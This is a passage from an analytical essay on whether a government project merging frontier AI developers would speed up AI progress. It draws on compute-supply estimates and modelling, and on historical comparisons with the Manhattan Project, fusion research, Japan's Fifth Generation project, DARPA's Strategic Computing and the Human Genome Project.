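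Suppose instead that the companies keep spending $828 billion a year and the government adds another Apollo-scale programme of $244 billion. If chipmakers could meet all the extra demand, the country's chip purchases would rise by about 30%, equivalent to two or three months of growth. If they couldn't produce any more, prices would rise by 30% and the country would get no extra chips. If prices rose by 10%, about 40% of the public money would be lost to the increase, partly because the companies' own budgets would buy fewer chips, an effect known as crowding out.

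Computing power in late 2026 looks closer to scarce than plentiful. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Meta blamed higher component prices for one budget increase, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the world's capacity to run AI systems grows three- or fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

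A government could still help one developer a great deal. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so another $244 billion would multiply its budget almost sixfold. But in a tight market, most of the chips would be diverted from other buyers. The spending would therefore pool compute through purchases, with the same limits as pooling it by government order.

To increase the total amount of computing power, the state has to speed up construction. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one or two years to build a data centre, two or three to build a very large one with its power plant, and four or five to build an advanced chip factory. Every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed. Governments can shorten the parts that depend on permits and grid connections. Some companies already build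 very quickly; xAI finished its first large data centre in 122 days. But a programme that began now and relied on a new chip factory would get little from it before 2031.

### Why a year of compute is not a year of progress

Berg and Ho acknowledge that the need for a sequence of smaller test runs weakens their estimate, since their project would make training runs about a thousand times larger. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly calls such experiments essential before a long and costly run in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

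Berg and Ho propose a training run 400 times larger than Grok 4's, which is about 2.6 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase hypothetically took eight months of testing, the project would need about 21 months, however many chips it had. Spare chips would let it run many tests at once, but it couldn't start a test that depended on another's result until that result was in.

Larger training runs also don't always produce clearly better systems. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably used more for GPT-5 once its experiments are included, so the estimate doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. But the size of the largest run is a poor measure of how fast the most advanced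 systems are improving.

Better methods also shorten the lead that pooling compute provides. If new methods make each unit of compute three times as useful every year, while compute itself grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A project with 4.5 times the compute is then ahead by log 4.5 / log 12 years, or about seven months instead of 13. The lead would be longer if the extra chips also helped researchers find new methods sooner.

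War over Taiwan would cut off the supply of most new chips. At the current growth rate, more than 60% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, so losing access to new chips would quickly slow the growth of a project's compute. A project that began the war with 4.5 times the compute of the largest company would, after 13 months, have less than that company would have had in peacetime. But companies would face the same shortage without a project. In a long war, when nobody could buy new chips, pooling the old ones might be the only way to do a much larger training run.

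### Compute overhang

A disorganised or deliberately cautious programme does less research with its compute, but it makes up some of the lost time later if it keeps getting more chips in the meantime.

Gan's model gives a formula for how much. A lab at full speed, with 50% of its compute on research, finishes in month 18. If it spends *x*% instead, it finishes in month *T*, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

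One unit is the research that a lab at full speed does in a month with its starting compute, leaving out the help it gets from better AI. The lab's compute quadruples every year, which doubles its pace, so it has done 31.7 units by month 18. A lab that spends half as much of its compute on research starts at 0.71 units a month. Its pace also doubles every year, and it reaches 31.7 units at month 22.1. AI systems speed up research as they improve, but at a given level of capability they help both labs equally, so both need the same number of units to reach that level.

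Halving the research share therefore delays the finish by about four months. If half the effort meant half the speed, the lab would finish in month 36. Most of the difference comes from the growth of compute. The square root accounts for little of it, because even if the pace fell in proportion to compute, the slower lab would finish in month 23.4.

A complete stop would also delay the lab by less than the length of the stop. If the lab did no research for a year and then went at full speed, it would have four times its original compute when it resumed and would finish in month 23.2, about five months later than without the stop. The same should be true of a merged project that got nothing done in its first year because its teams were arguing about software, as long as somebody kept building data centres.

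That condition may not hold. Companies buy chips because they expect better models to earn more money, and investors tend to add money in stages, after seeing some returns. A slowdown in research could therefore slow construction. The formula also gives the result if compute grows more slowly or stops growing.

| Growth of compute from the start | 50% of compute on research | 25% of compute on research |
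|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | month 18 | month 22.1 |
| Doubles every 12 months | month 22.5 | month 28.7 |
| Stops | month 31.7 | month 44.8 |

If halving the research share also caused companies to stop buying chips, arrival would move from month 18 to month 44.8, a delay of about 27 months instead of four. Only about half of that delay would come from the lower share itself.

Spending on chips is unlikely to stop entirely, and even constant spending would add a lot of compute for a while. If companies bought as many chips in 2027 as in 2026, and the chips were 30% better, the world's stock of compute would grow about 1.8-fold that year, close to the middle row of the table. Growth would then fall to about 1.6-fold in 2028. Demand for existing models also exceeds supply, so developers could move chips from research to serving customers and still earn a return on new chips. That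 demand would probably weaken after a year or two without better models, and construction would slow as a result. A short slowdown should therefore leave a larger overhang per year of slowdown than a long one.

### Being able to go faster and wanting to

Berg and Ho's pooling estimates suggest that one project would be faster than several companies. The race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that developers would choose to go slower if they had fewer competitors. These results are compatible because Berg and Ho keep effort the same and change the amount of compute, while the race models mostly keep compute the same and let developers choose their effort.

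Gan's formula can combine the two. Suppose that a merged project has 3.5 times the leading lab's compute, as the five American developers together had at the end of 2025, and that the leading lab would have finished in month 18. The last column assumes that bureaucracy, secrecy and lost staff make research 27% less productive, as in an earlier example.

| Share of the project's compute spent on research | No loss of productivity | 27% loss |
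|---|---|---|
| 50% | month 11.8 | month 14.7 |
| 25% | month 15.0 | month 18.4 |
| 14% | month 18.0 | month 21.7 |
| 5% | month 24.4 | month 28.6 |
| 1% | month 35.8 | month 40.6 |

The project could cut its research share from 50% to 14% before it became slower than the company it replaced, or only to about 27% with the loss of productivity. Pooling therefore lets its managers either go faster or be much more careful at the old speed. Their choice would depend mainly on why the government created the project.

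The $828 billion is partly the result of companies' fear of falling behind each other, and a single project might not spend as freely. Suppose the largest company's compute would have grown fourfold a year, and the project starts with 3.5 times as much. The project's advantage would disappear after about 35 months if its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, or after about 22 months if it grew twofold. After that, the project would have less compute than the company would have had alone. The advantage would last longer if the company's growth was going to slow anyway, which Epoch AI expects once the leading developers have taken most of the compute that others now use.

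## The atomic bomb and fusion programmes

The speed of a government project depends on both its computing power and how well the state organises research. People who argue about the second factor usually cite two past programmes. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is the standard example of a state speeding up a technology. Wentworth cites fusion power, still unfinished after seven decades of public funding, as an example of a state slowing one down.

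### The committee years, 1939 to 1941

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on them. Scientists had already approached the army and navy, which gave them no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Roosevelt set up a committee that October, and its first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the work in 1939 and 1940, which took place in university laboratories, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's short official history. The field was therefore tiny before the government got involved, though not quite empty, as Wentworth suggested.

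The early effort was slow partly because few people pushed for it. American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly knew what to do, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account. A small group of immigrants around the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard did most of the lobbying. Vannevar Bush, who took charge of the government's war research in June 1940, worried that uranium would yield power but not a weapon, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History explains. Two expert reviews, in May and July 1941, gave no assurance that a bomb would be ready in time for the war.

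Some of this caution was reasonable. Researchers did not show which form of uranium splits most usefully until March 1940, and they identified plutonium, the other bomb material, in February 1941. A committee with $100 million to spend in early 1940 wouldn't have known what to build.

A British report of July 1941 changed Bush's mind. In it, the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists studying whether a nuclear weapon was possible, calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and thought one could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production.

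The atomic bomb programmes are good evidence for the value of independent teams. A British group with fewer resources answered a question that the larger American effort had not. The British also made an important mistake when they dismissed plutonium and the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, both of which American laboratories later made work.

### Where the speed came from

The United States entered the war in December 1941, and money stopped being a constraint. In May 1942 Bush's advisers had four possible ways to make bomb material and couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible.

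The army took over construction that summer, which at first slowed the project. The officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and the project struggled to get a high enough priority for scarce materials. In September the army put Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon, in overall command. He obtained the site and a higher priority rating within two days. The reorganisation therefore delayed the project by one summer, much less than the year of disorganisation in some earlier examples. But the army was mostly adding factories to university research, which is easier than merging rival companies.

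Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, and the first test took place less than 31 months later, on 16 July 1945. Groves had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Priority mattered as much as the money. When copper was short, the Treasury lent the project almost 15,000 tons of silver for its magnets. When the war ended, the Tennessee site was using a seventh of the electricity produced in the United States.

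Pursuing several enrichment methods at once protected the Manhattan Project from bad guesses about which would work. Groves cancelled the centrifuge in November 1942 because the prototypes kept breaking, although centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. The gaseous diffusion plant, which many experts had ranked first, went without a working filter for so long that he reduced its role. He eventually passed partly enriched uranium from one process to the next. The project is a counterexample to the worry that a central project will back only one plan. The laboratories also competed to have their methods chosen, which Gosling thinks added to the urgency. Groves accepted the expense of running several methods because he valued time above money.

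He also skipped the pilot plants that a chemical company would normally build first. As a result, the electromagnetic plant had many faults. Its first production unit had to shut down in December 1943, and the first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have revealed these faults earlier, but building one would also have taken time.

Even so, the project took longer than its supporters had expected. The British estimate of July 1941 implied a bomb in mid-1943. By March 1942 Bush thought 1944 was possible, and by December he expected one in the first half of 1945. The expected date slipped by almost two years in 17 months, while the effort grew enormously. One reason was that estimates of how much material a bomb needed kept rising.

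Without the Manhattan Project, nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. There was no private market for one. The chemical company DuPont agreed to build the plutonium plants for one dollar above its costs, and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. Britain couldn't afford the factories while it was fighting, and tested its own bomb only in 1952, even though its scientists had worked at every site of the project. The first bomb would probably not have appeared before the early 1950s, so the project brought it forward by perhaps five years or more. That figure is a guess, but it's hard to see how the project could have slowed the bomb down.

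### What secrecy cost

Secrecy began before the army joined the programme. From June 1940 government scientists worked under strict compartmentalisation, with each knowing only what his own task required, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The Department of Energy recounts that Szilard opposed the policy so openly that Groves suspected him of being an enemy agent. Szilard argued during the war that nobody could list the inventions compartmentalisation had prevented until the government ended the policy.

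The bomb project might have adopted a simpler way to enrich uranium a year earlier if Groves had known more about the navy's research. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed the method, called thermal diffusion, and was working on it for the navy. But Roosevelt had excluded the navy from the bomb project, and Groves wasn't following its research. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told Groves that Abelson's method deserved another look. Groves then gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant about 20 times the size of Abelson's.

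Secrecy explains only part of that delay, because Bush had seen reports on thermal diffusion in 1942 and thought the method would take too long. The delay can't have affected the date of the July 1945 test, which used plutonium. At most it held back the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later.

Gosling thinks secrecy helped the project overall, because Groves could make decisions without the usual political arguments. The same secrecy would be harder to achieve in a modern AI project, because its data centres would be visible and its researchers would come from a field in which people change employers and talk to one another.

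### A race with Germany that was not happening

Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort, but Germany had decided against a crash programme by the time Roosevelt approved the factories. In June 1942 its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Germany also needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The three-to-four-year estimate was about right for the Americans, who needed a little over three years from June 1942.

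*The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes the German programme as continuing research that never became a large industrial project. Allied leaders didn't know this. Groves sent a special mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got, but it dispelled Allied fears only in 1944. For about two years, the United States was hurrying to beat a competitor that had largely dropped out. Better information in 1942 might have led to a slower project. By 1944 it didn't slow the work, because the factories were nearly finished and the war with Japan continued.

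### How the project sped up the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Soviet spies had kept their government well informed about the Manhattan Project during the war, but this did surprisingly little to speed up the Soviet programme. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), describing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, reports that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even on the eve of the American test. A KGB officer attributed this to the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific leader, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and they did the research themselves.

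Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov could then have anything he asked for, and chose to follow the American route. Beria insisted on an exact copy of the American plutonium bomb, although his scientists had designed a lighter one.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved vary. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on the website of a company that sells military jet flights, gives one to two years as the consensus of historians and Russian physicists. American forecasts made after the war suggest a larger saving. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* cites an estimate of 1951 for the first Soviet bomb, and quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1948 expected one no earlier than 1952 and perhaps not before 1970. If the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without spies, espionage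 saved it two to three years. But the forecasters may have underestimated Soviet scientists and engineers.

The saving may have been smaller, however. With a detailed design in hand, the Soviet crash programme took four years, whereas the Americans needed less than 31 months from the approval of their factories. War damage explains some of the difference, but a shortage of uranium, which the stolen design could do little to relieve, probably explains more. The Soviet Union had to get uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and search for deposits of its own.

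The American project also sped up the Soviet bomb by proving that such a weapon would work and by giving Stalin a reason to want one quickly. Each of these effects may have been larger than that of espionage. If the United States had not built a bomb, Soviet leaders might have kept treating the subject as a low priority for years. The project therefore brought forward both countries' bombs, though it still gave the United States a four-year lead.

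Stalin waited until the American programme had succeeded before reacting, whereas a rival in the earlier models reacts while the programme is still running. This delay is the main reason the American lead was so long. The United States reacted in turn when the Soviet test came sooner than Americans had expected. In January 1950, President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb after its supporters argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

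### Did centralisation slow fusion?

Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atoms, which requires holding an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in place. In Wentworth's account, many groups in the 1960s were trying different machines and learning quickly. Then supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma with magnets, showed how its performance should improve with size. They argued for one very large tokamak instead of many small experiments, and won most of the public money for about half a century. Wentworth thinks much better designs probably exist, but that nobody found them because research on alternatives mostly stopped.

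The participant who thought fusion had centralised because it was hard replied that today's fusion companies rely on materials, electronics and manufacturing that didn't exist in the 1960s. A third participant objected that these advances arrived over several decades, so they can't explain why so many companies appeared at about the same time. This participant thought a less centralised field would have tried newer superconductors in the 1990s.

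Advances in magnets help explain why some private fusion companies started when they did. Heninger, a former fusion researcher, explains in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025) that high-temperature superconductors had existed for decades, but mostly as specks of brittle material. In 2018 a group at MIT made one into a strong, metal-backed tape. Magnets made from the tape can be twice as strong as those planned for ITER, the large international tokamak, so a reactor needs only an eighth of the volume. That made a first reactor cheap enough for private investors. Most companies founded by academic fusion researchers plan to use the tape, so its development accounts for much of their timing. The tape might have existed sooner, however, if someone had spent more on magnets.

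Measured performance also fits Wentworth's story poorly. The tokamak became the leading design after 1969, when British scientists confirmed the surprisingly good results of a Soviet machine. Tokamaks then improved rapidly for almost three decades. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. Progress then stalled, and no tokamak had beaten this ratio when Heninger wrote in early 2025. The slowdown came long after governments had settled on the tokamak, so it fits better with the decision to put so much effort into ITER, a single machine that takes decades to build.

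Governments did neglect some alternatives. In 1986 the United States finished a large magnetic mirror, a different type of fusion machine, and closed it before running any experiments. But research on other alternatives continued. In 2022 an American laser facility that the government built mainly for weapons research got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. Ford (2024), in *A Public Path to Building a Star on Earth*, counts more than 40 fusion companies, with over $6 billion between them, working on tokamaks, mirrors, stellarators and less-explored designs. None has yet shown that Wentworth's better design exists.

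Low spending may also have slowed fusion. The American government has funded fusion since 1951, according to the Institute for Progress, and Gilinsky (2024) puts the total at $35 billion. That averages less than half a billion dollars a year. The Manhattan Project cost a similar amount in today's money, but spent nearly all of it in three years. *Your Book Review* recounts that officials in the 1970s offered several plans to deliver fusion in 15 to 30 years, depending on the budget. Heninger thinks a shortage of public money has held fusion back, and wonders whether a race would have helped. Fusion researchers cooperated extensively across the Iron Curtain after the British visit in 1969, so it was hard for them to ask for money to beat the Russians, as supporters of the moon landings had done.

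Centralisation may have slowed fusion, particularly after the 1990s, but small budgets and the difficulty of the problem could explain most of the slow progress. Fusion's history is therefore weak evidence for Wentworth's claim that merging AI developers would slow them massively.

### How far the two cases apply to AI

| | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Fusion, 1970s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
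| Private money without the state | small foundation grants | very little | hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Technical uncertainty | sound theory, first chain reaction in December | no design close to a working reactor | known methods still improving, path to AGI uncertain |
| Income from customers | none | none | large and growing |
| Foreign rival | feared, but not racing | mostly a partner | active, with room to speed up |

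The first row matters most for pace. Mint calls the bomb and AI "polar opposites" because the government started and ran the whole nuclear effort. Adding money had a huge effect in 1942 because so little had been spent before. Companies already spend so much on AI that no government could multiply the total by as much.

Gilinsky's comparison of fusion with the moon landings concerns the second row. In his view, money and coordination worked for the moon landings because nobody involved doubted that they were possible. The bomb was less certain to work. On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plant, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. AI would resemble the bomb if scaling up known methods leads to AGI, but it would be closer to fusion if AGI needs a new idea.

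Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, points to another difference. States guard nuclear weapons, but AI companies depend on spreading their products quickly and widely. A project that treated AI models like warheads would give up the sales that help pay for data centres, but it would also stop rivals from learning from those products. Gibbons takes the nuclear comparison mainly as a reason for caution, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers. An article in China-US Focus draws a similar comparison and concludes that no country can monopolise AI, because technology, talent and money now move freely. If so, the United States couldn't expect another four-year lead.

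People also choose these examples because their outcomes are striking. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, warns that historical analogies tend to comfort people because they already know the story ended tolerably. It is more useful to compare countries working on the same technology. During the Second World War the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had government-backed nuclear research, but only the American programme produced a bomb before the war ended. All five programmes had state direction, but the American one differed in the scale of its money, materials and factories. Fusion offers no such comparison, because until recently no country left the field to well-funded private companies.

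Neither case shows what happens when a state merges developers that are already moving fast. The bomb project could succeed despite its slow start because hardly anyone else was working on the problem. Twenty-six months passed between Roosevelt's first meeting about Einstein's letter, in October 1939, and America's entry into the war. If a merged AI project spent that long moving half as fast as its companies would have on their own, and then moved 25% faster than they would have, it would take 78 months from its start to catch up with where they would have been.

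## Public computing programmes and the race to sequence the human genome

Unlike early atomic bomb research, frontier AI already has thousands of researchers and several rich private developers, so programmes that began in busier fields are a closer comparison. In the 1980s Japan and the United States each funded a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, while the computer industry continued its own work. In the 1990s a private competitor joined the race to sequence the human genome when the public project was just over halfway to its deadline.

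### Japan's bet on logic programming

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop a new kind of computer for AI. The ministry and several computer companies set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to do the work. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Japan's electronics industry spent about 400 times as much on research in 1990 as the project did in an average year.

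The project committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by proving things from them. For example, if it is given that Anna is Ben's parent, Ben is Carla's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Anna is Carla's grandparent. Each step in such a proof is a logical inference. A typical workstation at the time could make about 100,000 inferences a second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and a billion. To reach that speed, ICOT planned special-purpose machines with many processors working in parallel. It allowed three years for initial research, four for the subsystems and three for a complete prototype.

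Logic programming proved hard to combine with parallel machines. A logic program can often apply several rules, and part of its appeal is that it can try one and go back to the others if it fails. This is hard to manage across many processors, so the project's languages made the program commit to one rule and drop the rest. Programs then ran in parallel more easily but lost much of the benefit of using logic.

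Ordinary computers also improved faster than the planners had expected. Suppose a special-purpose machine is ten times as fast as an ordinary computer when engineers start designing it, that it takes four years to build, and that ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months. By the time the machine works, it is 1.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, and a year later it has no advantage. ICOT's engineers built five working parallel machines, along with a database system, a legal reasoning program and a theorem prover. But customers could get better performance from general-purpose workstations, and the machines failed commercially.

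The Fifth Generation project's fixed ten-year plan probably made it harder to change course. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, call a fixed project period "extremely counter-creative". They also describe a conflict over staff, who were supposed to spend about four years at ICOT. Keeping the best people longer would have produced more science, while sending them back to their companies would have helped industry more, and the project did some of each.

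The project's most lasting product was probably the people it trained. Tokyo Weekender credits it with training scores of computer scientists in logic programming and parallel computing, and reports a committee's view that it massively advanced parallel processing. That praise is weak evidence if the committee was the one the ministry set up, as seems likely. But the planners were eventually right about parallel computing. When single processors stopped getting much faster in the early 2000s, the whole industry turned to parallel chips, though not to logic programming.

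### How the Japanese project helped create an American one

DARPA, the American defence department's advanced research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. In its official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Roland (2002), in a history also titled *Strategic Computing*, traces the programme to several causes. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought chips, parallel computers and AI software were all ready for large advances. The Reagan administration wanted to spend more on defence research, and Japan gave Congress a reason to hurry.

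Kahn began working on the idea in 1981, so some version of the programme might have gone ahead anyway, but fear of Japanese competition made it much easier to win support for. In April 1983 a leading congressional staff member warned DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that Japan would do to the American computer industry what it had done to the car industry. He urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million DARPA had requested for the first year. Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

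Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan and didn't share this alarm. They thought the Japanese were far behind the United States and taking the wrong approach. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress.

The Japanese computing project fits poorly with the theory that better information calms a race between states. The project was unusually open. The *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), for example, was written by a foreign researcher who visited in 1987 and then returned for a year on a grant that the American government helped to fund. The Americans who looked closely at the project weren't worried by it, but they were seeking funding and had no reason to reassure anyone.

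Rivals also reacted quickly. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the American bomb had worked, whereas Congress acted in the second year of a Japanese project that didn't produce a complete prototype until about 1992. American companies had already formed a research consortium in January 1983, and in 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust penalties for such joint ventures. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. A government can therefore provoke its rivals just by announcing an ambitious plan, years before it knows whether the plan will work.

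Japan started early, but according to Roland, the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. Roland credits this partly to Strategic Computing and partly to the chip companies, Microsoft and other research programmes. Some of Strategic Computing's own supporters thought Japan's choice of methods would have held it back whatever the Americans did.

### What Strategic Computing delivered

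DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, on top of its usual computing budget. It promised the army a vehicle that could drive itself, the air force a computer assistant for pilots, and the navy software to help plan battles. Many companies and university groups took part, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

All three applications were to use expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second. The planners thought a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 a second. The navy's software would need about 20,000.

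Computers became fast enough, but the expert systems didn't work at that scale. Thousands of rules took too long to write by hand and became hard to understand and control. Computer vision also wasn't good enough for the vehicle to reliably interpret what its cameras recorded. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. But the navy received two useful planning systems, and the work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded the 1983 goals.

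Poor management may have contributed to the failures. Roland counts at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long. Kahn wanted to build up basic technology and see what it made possible, while Cooper wanted specific military products by specific dates. Both left in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, whose job was to reconcile the two approaches. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987.

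*ARPA and SCI*, a review essay on Roland's book, argues instead that the managers had little to do with the failures, and that expert systems and self-driving vehicles failed because nobody knew how to make them work with the methods and computers of the time. This seems right for the programme's main targets. Better managers might have connected its parts more smoothly, but they couldn't have supplied the missing methods. Japan managed its project more steadily and didn't get the AI it hoped for either.

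The programme looks better when judged over ten years or more. It helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work and that companies could sell them. *ARPA and SCI* traces many of today's parallel designs to projects that DARPA supported in the 1980s. Carnegie Mellon University continued to develop the programme's self-driving vehicles. The same essay calls them direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, the driverless-car contest that helped start the present industry. A logistics program called DART helped the armed forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and by some accounts it was useful enough to justify everything the programme had spent on AI.

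DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, was less glamorous but may have mattered as much. It made many designs in one batch, so a student or researcher could email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. In 1989, its busiest year, it handled 1,880 projects. It fabricated early graphics chips and several influential processor designs. However, Kahn had funded MOSIS before Strategic Computing began, so the programme deserves credit only for expanding it.

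Public money also distorted the market it was meant to help. By 1993 two companies that DARPA favoured, Thinking Machines and Intel, had about two thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers. Congress's auditors complained that DARPA had neglected other suppliers and spent too much on hardware when the software was too primitive to use it well. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Some people thought DARPA's support had sheltered the company from ordinary customers for too long.

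### How a private competitor changed the genome project

The Human Genome Project aimed to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. It began in 1990 with a target date of 2005 and an expected cost of about $3 billion. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequence on an open website within 24 hours, under an agreement known as the Bermuda rules.

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence the whole genome within three years. That was four years ahead of the public project, and Venter said it would also be cheaper. The public project's leaders responded by asking for more money, bringing their completion date forward and making a rough draft the first priority, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

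| | Public plan before Celera | Celera's plan | Revised public plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | not a goal | not a goal | early, before the full sequence | both sides announced drafts in June 2000 and published them in February 2001 |
| Full sequence | 2005 | 2001 | 2003 | public project declared it complete in April 2003; Celera stopped at its draft |

The draft came about five years before the original deadline, but it had many gaps and errors, and that deadline was for a near-perfect sequence. Comparing the planned completion date with the actual one, in 2003, is fairer and gives a gain of about two years. Even the 2003 version left out about 8% of the genome, which researchers filled in only in 2022.

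Celera's entry doesn't account for all of the two years gained. The public project had spent much of its first eight years on maps, methods and smaller genomes, and was about to start large-scale sequencing when Celera appeared. Better sequencing machines were also coming onto the market, and both sides bought them. But Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers attributed the public project's faster schedule to Celera's entry. The timing supports this view, since the project changed its target date and priorities within months of Venter's announcement.

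The public project and Celera both used shotgun sequencing, which breaks DNA into small random pieces, reads each piece, and uses a computer to fit them back together. The public laboratories first divided the genome into large sections whose positions they knew. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, which was quicker but made the pieces harder to put in order. Two academic researchers had proposed that approach, and Celera could use the public project's data to help with the assembly. *Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges* describes the public project as a critical catalyst for the company's creation. The public project therefore helped create a competitor, which then sped up the public work.

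In the genome race, a private entrant made a public project hurry, and the project put off meeting its high standard of accuracy to release a draft sooner. This is roughly the reverse of race models in which a cautious public entrant slows private firms down. The draft's lower accuracy did little lasting harm because scientists could correct it later, but a developer that rushed out a dangerous AI system might not have the chance to correct its mistakes.

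### What Celera's restrictions cost

The public project gave its data away, while Celera needed paying customers. Venter proposed to release data every three months and, when critics objected, replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". When Celera published its draft in 2001, academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and companies that wanted to make products from it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

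Williams used this short period to measure how restrictions on a discovery affect later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were initially available only from Celera. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, which ended Celera's control. For each gene, Williams counted the scientific papers and checked whether researchers had linked it to a disease or other trait and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

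By 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Some of this difference arose because the public project had prioritised genes that scientists already thought were medically important. When Williams adjusted for how much researchers had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene and the gap in tests from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

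To deal with the problem more directly, Williams followed the same genes over time. Research on a gene increased in the first year after Celera lost control of it and stayed higher. Williams also compared the Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar amounts of earlier research, so which genes spent the extra year under Celera's control was close to random. Both groups were soon attracting similar numbers of new papers, but years later less was still known about what the genes in the 2003 group did. The results were consistent with an extra year of restriction putting research permanently one year behind.

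Williams estimates that, overall, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The individual results vary widely around that range, and some of the missing work may have moved to other genes. The effect is still strikingly large, given that the restrictions were mild and academics were formally exempt. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

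Patents may do less harm to later research than Celera's contracts did. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for patents on human genes and found that, on average, patents had no important effect on later research. A patent makes the discovery public and limits its commercial use, whereas Celera's contracts controlled access to the data itself. Secrecy in a national AI project would be more like Celera's contracts, and probably much stricter.

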